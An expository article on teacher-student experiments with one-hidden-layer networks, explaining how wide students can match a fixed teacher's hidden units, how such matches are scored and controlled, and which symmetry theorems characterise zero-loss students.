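# Teacher-student experiments on whether wide neural networks recover a teacher's hidden units

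## What a teacher-student experiment is

A teacher-student experiment is a way to study how neural networks learn on a problem whose answer the experimenter already knows. The experimenter sets the weights of one network, the teacher, at the start and never changes them. The number the teacher outputs for each input becomes that input's label. A second network, the student, starts from random weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the student's outputs come close to the labels. In *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025), for instance, the teacher is a random, untrained network used only to supply a learning problem of adjustable difficulty.

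In ordinary training, the labels come from real-world data, such as photographs that people have tagged, and nobody knows which weights the network should learn. In a teacher-student experiment, the labels come from a teacher network whose weights are known, so researchers can compare the trained student with the teacher part by part. In particular, they can check whether a student with more hidden units than the task needs has learned the teacher's units.

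### The two networks and the training rule

Most of this work uses networks with one hidden layer. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each hidden unit multiplies those numbers by $d$ weights of its own, its incoming weights $w$, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation function. The network's output is the sum of all the units' activations, each multiplied by one further number, the unit's readout weight $a$. For a teacher with $M$ hidden units and a student with $K$ this gives

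$$f^*(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} a^*_m\,\sigma(w^*_m\cdot x), \qquad f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x),$$

where the stars mark the teacher's fixed numbers and $w\cdot x$ is the weighted sum. Papers differ in small ways. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, add a constant, called a bias, to each weighted sum and another to the output. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, leave the biases out and divide each weighted sum by $\sqrt{d}$, which keeps it at a moderate size when $d$ is large.

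Three activation functions come up again and again:

- ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero.
- Erf, in the form $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, is a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1.
- Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is ReLU with the corner rounded off.

Training lowers the squared loss

$$L=\tfrac12\big\langle (f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over inputs. If the average runs over the whole input distribution, as though data were unlimited, $L$ is the population loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. With a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the step size, and $\sigma'$ for the slope of the activation function, the updates are

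$$w_k \leftarrow w_k-\eta\,a_k\big\langle (f-f^*)\,\sigma'(w_k\cdot x)\,x\big\rangle,\qquad a_k\leftarrow a_k-\eta\,\big\langle (f-f^*)\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x)\big\rangle .$$

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from one example or a handful instead of the full average. Gradient flow is an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The teacher enters these formulas only through $f^*(x)$, a single number per input, and neither formula refers to individual teacher units. If a student unit finishes with the same incoming weights as teacher unit 2, it has learned those weights from the summed output alone, which is why the result is interesting. This process, in which a student unit becomes strongly correlated with one particular teacher unit during training, is called specialisation.

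Some experiments train only the incoming weights and hold every readout weight at the same value. Physicists call that network a soft committee machine. Saad and Solla used it with erf units in the mid-1990s in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) still uses uniform readouts. Fixing the readout weights changes what can happen to student units that aren't needed to match the teacher.

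### Width, and two meanings of "over-parameterised"

The width ratio is $K/M$. At a ratio of 1, the student has as many hidden units as the teacher. Above 1, the student has more, and teacher-student papers usually call it over-parameterised.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "over-parameterised" usually means that a network has more adjustable weights than training examples. Goldt and colleagues preferred to compare the student with the teacher because that comparison is simple to quantify, and because they thought counting weights against examples was poorly justified for non-linear functions. Tian (2020), in *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension*, calls a student with more units than its teacher "over-realized". A student can easily be over-parameterised by one measure and not by the other. For example, if a teacher has 2 units, a student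 has 4, and each input has 10 numbers, the student has 4 × (10 + 1) = 44 weights without biases. If it is trained on 10,000 examples, it is over-parameterised relative to the teacher, at a width ratio of 2, but the examples outnumber its weights by more than 200 to 1.

### What a known teacher buys

When a network trained on photographs stops improving at a mediocre error, it is hard to tell why. The network may be too small, the labels may be too few or contain mistakes, or training may have got stuck even though the network was large enough and the data good enough.

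A perfect solution exists whenever the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher ($K\ge M$). If the readout weights are adjustable, $M$ of the student's units can copy the teacher's weights, and the rest can have their readout weights set to zero. As Sandbrink and colleagues point out, the smallest sufficient width is also known by construction, provided the teacher has no redundant units. Two teacher units with identical incoming weights could merge into one, and a teacher whose output is zero everywhere has nothing to reconstruct, as Tian notes.

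Each label takes only one pass through the teacher, so experimenters can generate as many as they need. Saad and Solla drew a new independent input for every update, so the number of examples also measures training time. Noise can be added deliberately, as Goldt and colleagues do when they randomly perturb the labels to see how the student's extra units respond. But if a student with enough units and plenty of clean labels converges to a loss well above zero, the likely cause is gradient descent and its starting point.

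The drawback of this setup is that learning from a random teacher on inputs drawn from a bell curve is very unlike learning from photographs. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (Carleo, Cirac and colleagues, 2019) describes the next challenge for this approach as finding solvable models that reproduce what practical networks do.

### Three questions to keep apart

A trained student is a function match for the teacher if it gives the same outputs on the inputs considered. The loss directly measures how closely the outputs match.

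Whether the student contains the teacher's units is another matter. A unit match means that a student unit has the same incoming weights as a teacher unit, up to the symmetries of the activation function. (With ReLU, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its readout weight changes nothing, so only the direction of the incoming weights can be compared.) A function match need not bring a unit match with it. The plainest case is a network with no curve at all, $\sigma(z)=z$. The teacher's output is then

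$$f^*(x)=\Big(\sum_m a^*_m w^*_m\Big)\cdot x,$$

and every student whose own sum $\sum_k a_k w_k$ comes to the same vector matches it perfectly, whatever its individual units look like. Zero loss reveals nothing about the units there. Curved and kinked activations pin the units down far more tightly, though with exceptions that Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, have catalogued.

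The third question is whether gradient descent reaches a match from a random start. Training can miss a solution even when one exists. The textbook example is XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Two hidden units are enough to represent it, but researchers have known since the 1980s that gradient descent finds a solution more easily with a larger hidden layer. Failed runs often get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point where the loss is above zero and no small change of the weights lowers it.

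The answer to this third question is a rate, because the outcome depends on the random start. Sandbrink and colleagues define a teacher's learnability as the probability that a student reaches the global minimum. They estimate it by training many students on the same teacher and finding the fraction whose loss falls below $10^{-18}$. The rate varies a good deal with the student's width and the choice of teacher. Martinelli and colleagues report that students without spare units get stuck at high loss, while students four times as wide as the teacher reliably come close to zero. For some hard teachers, even students twice as wide as the teacher rarely match it.

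### Two teacher units, four student units

The first two questions can have different answers, as a small example shows. Each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation is ReLU, and the teacher has two units and computes $f^*(x)=2\max(0,x_1)-\max(0,x_2)$. Here are two students of width 4 that match it exactly.

| | Incoming weights | Readout weight |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, unit 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
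| Teacher, unit 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Student A, unit 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Student A, unit 2 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Student A, unit 3 | (0, 1) | −0.4 |
| Student A, unit 4 | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| Student B, unit 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Student B, unit 2 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Student B, unit 3 | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Student B, unit 4 | (1, 1) | −3 |

For the input (3, 2), the teacher outputs 2·3 − 2 = 4. Student A outputs 1.5 + 4.5 − 0.8 − 1.2 = 4, and student B outputs 6 − 2 + 15 − 15 = 4. Both students also match the teacher on every other input, so the loss and the error term $f-f^*$ in both update rules are zero, and training doesn't change either student.

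In student A, units 1 and 2 form a duplicate group because both copy the first teacher unit. Their readout weights add up to that unit's readout weight of 2. Any pair with this sum works, such as 0.5 and 1.5, 1 and 1, or 7 and −5, so infinitely many students have this arrangement. In student B, units 3 and 4 form a zero group because they match no teacher unit and their contributions cancel. Both students contain every teacher unit at least once, but comparing the weight lists unit by unit, in order, would not show this for student A, because its second unit looks nothing like the teacher's second.

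If every readout in the teacher and the student is fixed at 1, as in a soft committee machine, Student A's solution no longer works, because two full copies of a unit would contribute twice that unit's output. The spare units' contribution has to vanish in some other way. Goldt and colleagues found that in erf networks of this kind, the spare units behave as if each were learning from a teacher unit whose incoming weights are all zero.

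Such students are easy to construct, but constructing one doesn't show whether training would produce it. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) uses one student assembled by hand from groups of replicas of the teacher's units, with a parameter between 0 and 1 for the mismatch, and another trained on the teacher's labels. Tian shows a trained example close to the table, with two-number inputs, 2 teacher units and 6 student units. In that run, the readout weights of the student units that align with no teacher unit shrink towards zero. This is a single small run, so it is little more than an illustration.

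### Where the setup comes from

The idea grew out of statistical physics. In the 1980s physicists began to analyse neural networks with tools built for disordered magnets. They first asked how many random patterns a network can store and then, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues recount in *Neural networks* (2023), how well it generalises from examples of a rule. A second network is a convenient way to supply the rule. Carleo and colleagues credit Elizabeth Gardner with pioneering this line of work and cite her 1989 paper with Bernard Derrida, *Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks*. In the same year *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* studied how a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, infers a rule from the noisy examples of a "reference perceptron". It is a little unclear who came first, as the physicist Florent Krzakala's conference slides also list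 Carnevali and Patarnello (1987) and Tishby, Levin and Solla (1989). Work on hidden layers followed, including Saad and Solla's equations for how student units pair off with teacher units. Carleo and colleagues say the field peaked in the early 1990s and had little influence on machine learning, where theorists wanted guarantees that hold for any input distribution. Interest returned from about 2017, when it was clear that those guarantees did not explain why deep networks large enough to fit completely random labels still generalised well on real ones. In 2019 Goldt and colleagues described a "surge of interest" in extending the old results.

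### How it differs from distillation

Engineers also train "students" on the outputs of "teachers" in distillation, but for a different purpose. Distillation typically starts from a large trained network and aims for one that needs less compute and performs about as well, so the student is often smaller than the teacher and may have a different architecture. Only the student's performance matters, and Martinelli and colleagues note that nobody expects it to compute exactly the same function as the teacher, even when the two are the same size. In their own work, which tries to recover a teacher's weights from its students, any rise in the imitation loss is unacceptable because a network can approximate the teacher's function well with quite different hidden units.

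Tian connects distillation to teacher-student theory by viewing both networks in distillation, the large pre-trained one and the condensed one, as students. In his view, their teacher is a small network that nobody has access to and that could have generated the data. Teacher-student theory would need such a network to exist to apply in practice.

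## Choosing the teacher, the data and the measure of a match

The choice of teacher and data determines how hard the teacher's hidden units are to find, and the choice of score determines what counts as finding them. Papers make these choices differently, so their match rates are hard to compare directly.

### Random, constructed and pre-trained teachers

Most teachers are random. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, for example, draws every teacher weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one over the size of the previous layer. This is simple and suits the mathematics, but it also settles the angles between the teacher's units. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the density of the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $d$ dimensions:

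$$h(\theta)=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(\sin\theta)^{d-2},\qquad 0\le\theta\le\pi .$$

In two dimensions every angle is equally likely. As $d$ grows, the power of the sine makes angles far from 90° increasingly rare. The cosine of the angle averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.71 for $d=2$, 0.22 for $d=20$ and 0.04 for $d=784$, the number of pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A random teacher with far fewer units than input dimensions therefore has nearly orthogonal units.

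Martinelli and colleagues call such teachers easy for this reason, and a short calculation suggests why. On Gaussian inputs, the activations of two ReLU units without biases, at an angle $\theta$, have the correlation

$$c(\theta)=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta-1}{\pi-1},$$

which follows from the closed form that Sandbrink and colleagues use for the average product of two ReLU activations. At 90° the correlation is zero. A student unit that copies one teacher unit then explains none of the other's variation, and that error remains in full to attract a second student unit. At 22.5° the correlation is 0.90. One student unit near the pair accounts for most of what both do, and the small remaining error pulls only weakly towards separating them.

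Constructed teachers let researchers vary the difficulty. Martinelli and colleagues built 150 teachers whose units often switch on along parallel lines or planes, which gives checkerboard-like functions related to XOR. Sandbrink and colleagues compared random teachers with two other kinds. In one, the incoming weights point in directions as different as possible and half the readout weights are negative. In the other, all the incoming weights lie within a narrow cone and every readout weight is +1. Tian varied how much each unit matters by making the readout strength of teacher unit $j$ proportional to $1/j^p$. With $p=0$ all units are equally strong, and with $p=1$ the twentieth unit is a twentieth as strong as the first.

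Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Luck Matters*, drew each teacher weight at random from a short list of values between −0.5 and 0.5 and made sure that the units in a layer differed, so that they would overlap only weakly. Their theorems assume weak overlap, so their experiments test the theory where its main assumption is likely to hold.

A pre-trained teacher has already learned from real data. Tian and colleagues used two teachers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was fully connected and classified 54.95% of images correctly, and the other was convolutional and reached 86.4%. The teacher's outputs serve as the labels, so a perfect solution exists even if the teacher classifies images badly. Pre-trained teachers have more realistic weights, but some of their units may be unnecessary. In his later paper, Tian first pruned the teacher, keeping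 its strong units.

### Inputs, samples and noise

Researchers usually choose Gaussian inputs with independent components because the population loss then depends on the incoming weights only through their inner products. Images, by contrast, are thought to lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates of about 14 dimensions for MNIST and about 35 for CIFAR-10, whose input space has 3,072.

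If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every image, a student unit's weight on that pixel never affects the output or receives a gradient, so it keeps its random starting value. The student unit can therefore behave exactly like a teacher unit on every image and still have different incoming weights.

Goldt, Mézard and their co-authors also built a model in which the teacher acts on the few hidden coordinates of such a surface while the student receives the full input. The two networks' weight vectors then have different numbers of entries, so the usual way of matching units is undefined. *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (2020) finds that perfect learning is impossible in that setting.

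The next choice is between fresh samples and a fixed set. If every update uses a new input, the student can't memorise examples, and its average training error estimates the population loss. A fixed set (10,000 inputs for Sandbrink and colleagues, 30,000 for Martinelli and colleagues) makes it practical to train on all the data at once, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness between runs on the same teacher. But the point where a ReLU unit switches on can be learned only if inputs fall on both sides of it, and a finite set covers only a bounded region. Tian and colleagues saw unit matching stall in a convolutional student when they replaced fresh Gaussian samples with a fixed set.

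If the labels contain noise with standard deviation $s$, even a perfect copy of the teacher has an average loss of $s^2/2$ on fresh noisy labels. Goldt and colleagues therefore measure the student's error against the teacher's noiseless output.

### Readout weights, width, starting weights and stopping

Holding every readout weight at 1, as in a soft committee machine, rules out duplicate groups. Goldt and colleagues also tried fixing the readouts at $1/M$ in the teacher and $1/K$ in the student, which allows duplicates again. If $K=2M$, two copies with readouts of $1/(2M)$ add up to one teacher unit. Either way, fixed readouts give the student the correct signs without having to learn them.

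*Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) fixes even more. Its networks have two hidden layers, and the student uses the teacher's first and last weight matrices, so training changes only the middle one. This isolates the dynamics of a single layer, but it also fixes which student unit corresponds to which teacher unit, so the experiment can't show whether a student finds the pairing by itself.

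Experimenters also choose the width ratio. Tian and colleagues tried values from 1 to 50.

The scale of the student's starting weights can determine whether its units move. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that a two-layer ReLU network with large random starting weights can be trained "lazily", fitting the labels while its weights hardly change. A lazy student can approach a function match without any of its units learning a teacher unit. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that a student with all weights at zero stays there. If its units start exactly orthogonal to all the teacher's units, they never gain overlap with them. Small random weights avoid both problems, since their cosine with a teacher unit is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size and almost never exactly zero.

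The stopping rule separates students that are stuck from those that are only slow. Sandbrink and colleagues give each run up to four hours of processor time. They first follow gradient flow with a solver, then finish the descent with a second method that also uses the curvature of the loss. Tian reports match rates after 5 and after 100 passes through the data. Training length matters when the teacher's units are unequal, because students take much longer to match the weak ones.

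### Six ways to score a match

Each score below compares student unit $k$ with teacher unit $m$ or summarises all such comparisons. In the correlation, $\tilde h_k(x_i)$ is unit $k$'s activation on test input $i$, standardised to have mean zero and standard deviation one over the $n$ test inputs.

| Score | Formula | What the score does not reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap matrix | $R_{km}=w_k\cdot w^*_m/d$ | Biases and readout weights; it mixes direction with length |
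| Cosine between incoming weights | $\cos\theta_{km}=\dfrac{w_k\cdot w^*_m}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert w^*_m\rVert}$ | Biases and readout weights |
| Correlation of activations | $\rho_{km}=\dfrac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde h_k(x_i)\,\tilde h^*_m(x_i)$ | Readout weights; incoming weights in directions the inputs don't cover |
| Mean best correlation | $\bar\rho=\dfrac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k\rho_{km}$ | Readout weights, duplicates and leftover student units |
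| Share of teacher units matched | Fraction of $m$ with $\max_k\rho_{km}>0.95$ | The same, and how close the misses were |
| Alignment in angle and bias | $\sin\theta_{km}\le\varepsilon$ and $\lvert b_k-b^*_m\rvert\le\varepsilon$ | Readout weights; whether the two units point the same way or in opposite directions |

Goldt and colleagues use the overlap matrix $R$ and two similar matrices, $Q_{kl}=w_k\cdot w_l/d$ for pairs of student units and $T_{mn}=w^*_m\cdot w^*_n/d$ for pairs of teacher units. With Gaussian inputs, these three matrices and the readout weights determine the population loss exactly. Duplicates are easy to see in $R$ as several large entries in one teacher unit's column. But the entries also depend on the lengths of the weight vectors, which are arbitrary in a ReLU network. Dividing by the lengths removes this dependence and gives the cosine, $R_{km}/\sqrt{Q_{kk}T_{mm}}$.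 For erf units, which are unchanged when all their weights switch sign, the right measure is the cosine's absolute value.

Tian and colleagues use correlations between activations because their networks are deep. Above the first hidden layer, a student unit has more incoming weights than a teacher unit if the student's layer below is wider, and those weights come in a different order, so the two sets of weights can't be compared directly by cosine. Activations can still be compared on a shared set of inputs. Tian and colleagues also check how highly the best-matching student units ranked before training. For each teacher unit, they find the student unit that correlates best with it after training, look up that student unit's initial rank, and average these ranks.

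Tian's threshold of 0.95 is fairly loose, because the formula for $c(\theta)$ gives two ReLU units without biases a correlation of 0.95 when they are still about 15° apart. If two teacher units are 30° apart, a single student unit halfway between them counts as a match for both. His alignment criterion is stricter when $\varepsilon$ is small, and it assumes incoming weights rescaled to length 1. But since $\sin\theta=\sin(180°-\theta)$, a student unit pointing in the opposite direction to the teacher unit also passes the angle test.

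None of the six scores uses the student's readout weights. In the earlier example, student B's first unit has the correct incoming weights (1, 0) and a readout weight of 2. Changing that readout weight to −2 changes the output for the input (3, 2) from 4 to −8, but every score stays the same. Student B's mean best correlation is a perfect 1, and its two leftover units don't affect that score. Martinelli and colleagues partly address these problems by reporting the number of units they recover divided by $M$ alongside the average cosine distance, $1-\cos\theta$.

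### The score an untrained student gets

A wide student has many units, so some will resemble a teacher unit by chance. How closely they do is calculated below from the angle density of Cai and colleagues, not measured in an experiment.

Fix one teacher unit and draw the student's incoming weights in random directions with $d=20$. The probability that one student unit has a cosine above $t$ with the teacher unit is

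$$p(t)=\frac{\int_0^{\arccos t}(\sin\theta)^{18}\,d\theta}{\int_0^{\pi}(\sin\theta)^{18}\,d\theta}.$$

This gives $p(0.45)\approx 0.02$, or 1 in 50, and $p(0.60)\approx 0.002$, or 1 in 500. With $K$ student units, the expected number above $t$ is $K\,p(t)$. On average, then, one unit out of 50 exceeds 0.45, and one out of 500 exceeds 0.60. These are the typical sizes of the best cosine. For the median best cosine, solve $(1-p(t))^K=\tfrac12$, which gives slightly higher values of 0.48 and 0.62. The same equation gives the medians for other sizes:

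| Input dimension | Best of 10 units | Best of 50 units | Best of 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 784 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The score rises with width even before training. Tian and colleagues, for example, use 20-dimensional inputs for their fully connected networks. In their width comparison, the teacher's lowest layer has 10 units and the student's has 10 to 500, for ratios of 1 to 50. They score activations rather than weights, but the formula for $c(\theta)$ converts cosines between weights into correlations between activations. For ReLU units without biases, median cosines of 0.34, 0.48 and 0.62 correspond to correlations of about 0.27, 0.41 and 0.55. Lazy students would keep roughly these values throughout training, so a plot of score against width would make wider students appear to have learned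 the teacher's units better, even though none had learned any.

A correlation threshold of 0.95 makes the probability of a chance match negligible in 20 dimensions, but not in two. In two dimensions, a random ReLU unit without a bias lands within 15° of a given teacher unit about one time in twelve, so an untrained student with 8 units "matches" about half of the teacher's units. Two-dimensional experiments, which are popular because they are easy to draw, therefore need a much stricter criterion.

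### Controls

The simplest control is to score an untrained student of the same width, initialized from the same distribution, and report both scores. The trained student's own initial weights can serve as this control. Only the increase over the untrained score can be attributed to training.

A one-to-one assignment gives each teacher unit a different student unit, so a single student unit can't count as a match for several teacher units. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total score. Sandbrink and colleagues use this method to measure how similar students are to their teachers before training. They score each pair by $a_k a^*_m\,(w_k\cdot w^*_m)$, which also accounts for the readout signs. For ReLU networks, they count a pair as having no overlap if $a_k a^*_m$ and $w_k\cdot w^*_m$ are both negative, because the two sign errors don't cancel. An untrained baseline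 is still needed with one-to-one assignment, because when $K$ is much larger than $M$, the teacher units rarely compete for the same student unit and the chance level hardly falls.

It also leaves every duplicate unpaired, although duplicates do useful work. The last control therefore looks at the output. First merge each duplicate group into one unit by adding up its readout weights. Then remove all the units that match no teacher unit, and compare the reduced network $f_{\text{red}}$ with the full student on fresh inputs:

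$$\frac{\big\langle (f(x)-f_{\text{red}}(x))^2\big\rangle}{\big\langle f(x)^2\big\rangle}\approx 0 .$$

The unmatched units have to be removed together. Removing both from student B leaves its output unchanged, but removing only the third unit changes its output for (3, 2) from 4 to −11. Because unmatched units can cancel each other in this way, small readout weights are not a reliable sign of one. Tian plots the size of each student unit's readout weights against its best correlation, which is a quick way to spot units that have faded out, but student B's unmatched units have readouts of 3 and −3 and would look important on such a plot. Some unmatched units may also add a constant or a linear function to the output, so Martinelli and colleagues fit a linear correction after removing them.

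## What a perfect fit implies about the student's units

A student with zero population loss gives the same output as its teacher on every input. The implications for its hidden units depend mostly on the activation function. With some activations, the student must contain an exact copy of every teacher unit. A ReLU student's units must switch on or off along the same boundaries as the teacher's, but they may be active on the opposite side. With linear or quadratic units, a perfect student need not contain any of the teacher's units.

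*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) recounts that Sussmann showed in 1992 that the function computed by a minimal-width network, one with no spare units, determines its weights up to the order of the units and sign flips. The question is harder when the student has more units than it needs.

### Every unit is a copy or cancels out

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, settled that case for one hidden layer without biases, under three conditions:

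- The activation function is smooth, $\sigma(0)\neq0$, and infinitely many of its even-order derivatives at zero, and infinitely many of its odd-order ones, are non-zero.
- The inputs cover the whole input space.
- No narrower network can reproduce the teacher, and the only networks of width $M$ that do so are the teacher and its reorderings.

Every unit of a zero-loss student then belongs to a duplicate group or a zero group, and every teacher unit has at least one copy. (A single copy counts as a duplicate group of one, and a unit with a readout weight of zero as a zero group of one.)

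The proof looks at the outputs along a straight line through the origin, $x=tu$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $t$ varies. If student and teacher agree everywhere, all their derivatives with respect to $t$ agree at $t=0$. The $n$-th derivative of one unit's contribution, $a\,\sigma(t\,w\cdot u)$, is $a\,(w\cdot u)^n\sigma^{(n)}(0)$ at that point. So for every $n$ with $\sigma^{(n)}(0)\neq0$,

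$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,(w_k\cdot u)^n=\sum_{m=1}^{M} a^*_m\,(w^*_m\cdot u)^n .$$

Moving everything to one side and combining units that have identical incoming weights leaves a sum $\sum_\ell c_\ell\,\beta_\ell^{\,n}=0$, where each $\beta_\ell=w_\ell\cdot u$ belongs to a different weight vector and $u$ is chosen so that the $\beta_\ell$ are all different. As $n$ grows, the term with the largest $|\beta_\ell|$ dominates. With $\beta$ values of 3 and 2, for example, $3^{20}$ is already more than 3,000 times $2^{20}$, so the smaller term can't cancel the larger one, and the larger one's coefficient must be zero. If the two largest are 3 and −3, the even values of $n$ give $c_1+c_2=0$ and the odd values give $c_1-c_2=0$, so both coefficients are zero. This is why the theorem needs derivatives of both even and odd order. Repeating the argument for the remaining terms shows that every coefficient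 is zero.

A coefficient of zero means the student's total readout for that weight vector equals the teacher's. For the weight vector of teacher unit $m$, the total is $a^*_m$, which isn't zero, so at least one student unit must have that weight vector. For any other weight vector, the total is zero.

The softplus function plus a steep sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^z)+1/(1+e^{-4z})$, meets the conditions. With this activation, take the earlier teacher, which has incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and readout weights 2 and −1, and a student of width 5:

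| Student C | Incoming weights | Readout weight | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (1, 0) | 3.5 | Duplicate of teacher unit 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0) | −1.5 | Duplicate of teacher unit 1 |
| Unit 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | Copy of teacher unit 2 |
| Unit 4 | (1, 1) | 3 | Zero group |
| Unit 5 | (1, 1) | −3 | Zero group |

For the input (1, 2), the weighted sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the activations are about 2.295, 3.127 and 4.049. The teacher outputs 2 × 2.295 − 3.127 ≈ 1.46. The student's first two units contribute (3.5 − 1.5) × 2.295, the third contributes −3.127 and the last two cancel, so the student also outputs about 1.46.

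Student C has 15 weights, and four numbers can vary without changing its output: how units 1 and 2 split their readout, the two incoming weights that units 4 and 5 share, and the size of units 4 and 5's opposite readouts. Other perfect students arrange the roles differently, and Şimşek and colleagues' formula gives 320 arrangements in total for $M=2$ and $K=5$. If no unit is idle, each of the five copies one of the two teacher units and each teacher unit is copied at least once, which gives $2^5-2=30$ arrangements. Of the remaining arrangements, 70 have one unit in a zero group, 120 have two such units and 100 have three.

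When the student and teacher have equal width, the perfect students are $M!$ isolated points in weight space, one for each order of the units. Adding one spare unit connects these arrangements, so a student can move from any order to any other while its loss stays at zero. The spare unit has a readout of zero, so its incoming weights can change to match those of a working unit without affecting the output. The readout can then shift gradually from the working unit to the spare one, after which the old unit's incoming weights are free to change.

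Şimşek and colleagues also tested the classification by training 50 students of width 10 on a teacher with 4 units, using an activation that meets the conditions. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$, and each of their 500 units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a zero group. Of the units in zero groups, 34 had a readout weight of zero and 54 cancelled in pairs. The training inputs were only 1,681 points on a two-dimensional grid, far short of the full coverage the theorem assumes, so the result seems to hold somewhat more widely than has been proved.

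### What biases and common activations add

Most common activation functions don't meet the conditions. All of tanh's even-order derivatives vanish at zero, and softplus has only one non-zero odd-order derivative there. The missing derivatives leave gaps in the system of equations, and each gap allows further kinds of perfect student, which Martinelli and colleagues catalogued.

| Activation | Identity | What a perfect student may also contain |
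|---|---|---|
| Tanh, erf | $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$ | Copies with the signs of all incoming and readout weights reversed |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$ | Reversed copies that are off by a constant; pairs that add up to a constant |
| Softplus, GELU, SiLU | $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ | Copies with reversed incoming weights that are off by a linear function; groups that add up to a linear function |
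| ReLU | The same, and $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for $c>0$ | The same, with any unit's incoming weights multiplied by $c$ and its readout divided by $c$ |

When units have biases, a copy must match the teacher unit's bias as well as its incoming weights. Biases also allow one more kind of student unit, whose incoming weights are all zero. With bias $b$, this unit outputs the constant $\sigma(b)$ for every input, and the output bias or another constant unit can cancel its contribution.

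Linear functions are harder to cancel because the output has no linear term of its own, so if one group of units adds a linear function, other units have to remove it. In one of Martinelli and colleagues' examples, a softplus student with 16 units matched a 4-unit teacher to an error of about $10^{-11}$, and four of the student's units together reproduced a single teacher unit. Two of the four reproduced the teacher unit with a linear error, and the other two canceled that error.

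Reversal can happen even without spare units. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives two ReLU networks of width 3 that compute the same function. Every readout weight is 1, and the other numbers are:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Weights (1, 1), bias −2 | Weights (−1, −1), bias 2 |
| Unit 2 | Weights (−1, 0), bias −1 | Weights (1, 0), bias 1 |
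| Unit 3 | Weights (0, −1), bias −1 | Weights (0, 1), bias 1 |
| Output bias | −6 | −10 |

For the input (3, 2), the first network gives 3 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −3 and the second gives 0 + 4 + 3 − 10 = −3. Every unit in one network is the reverse of a unit in the other. The outputs match because the three incoming weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), add up to zero, so the linear errors from the three reversals cancel and leave only a constant. In general, a set of units can reverse together without other units compensating only if their incoming weights, multiplied by their readouts, add up to zero. A random teacher almost never has such a set. Ramakrishnan proved that the identity $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ is the only source of ReLU symmetries beyond the obvious ones, such as reordering, rescaling and merging duplicates.

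With finite data, a student can also have ReLU units whose boundaries lie outside the region that the inputs cover. Such a unit is either off for all the data or linear on all of it, and a single linear one can supply a linear correction. Martinelli and colleagues show how to reduce a 12-unit ReLU student with a loss of $10^{-16}$ to its 4-unit teacher. They merge duplicates, remove idle units, replace units whose boundaries lie outside the data with linear functions, merge units that share a boundary but are active on opposite sides of it, and then reverse the units that are active on the wrong side. The remaining linear terms sum to zero, which confirms that the reduced network is the teacher.

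### ReLU students share boundaries, not always directions

A ReLU unit is the sum of a V-shaped part and a linear part, because $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$. The V has its kink on the unit's boundary, where the weighted sum plus any bias is zero, and is the same whichever side of the boundary the unit is active on. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply each unit's readout weight by the length of its incoming weights (including the bias) and add up these products over the units that share a boundary. They prove that the symmetries in the catalogue can turn one ReLU network into another exactly when these totals agree on every boundary and the remaining linear functions also agree.

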